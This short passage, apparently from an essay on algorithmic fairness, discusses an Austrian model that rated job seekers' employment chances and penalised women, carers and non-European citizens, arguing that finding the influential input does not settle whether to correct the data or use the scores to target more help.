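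Knowing which input affected a decision doesn't settle what to do about it. Fahimi and colleagues discuss an Austrian model that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. It openly counted being a woman, caring for relatives and having a non-European citizenship against them. The employment service gave support only to people whose estimated chances were between 25% and 66%, so a lower score could exclude a woman from support. If the model relied on outdated records, its developers could fix it with better data. But if women did have worse chances, adjusting their scores would only hide the problem, and the service could have used the original scores to give those women more help.
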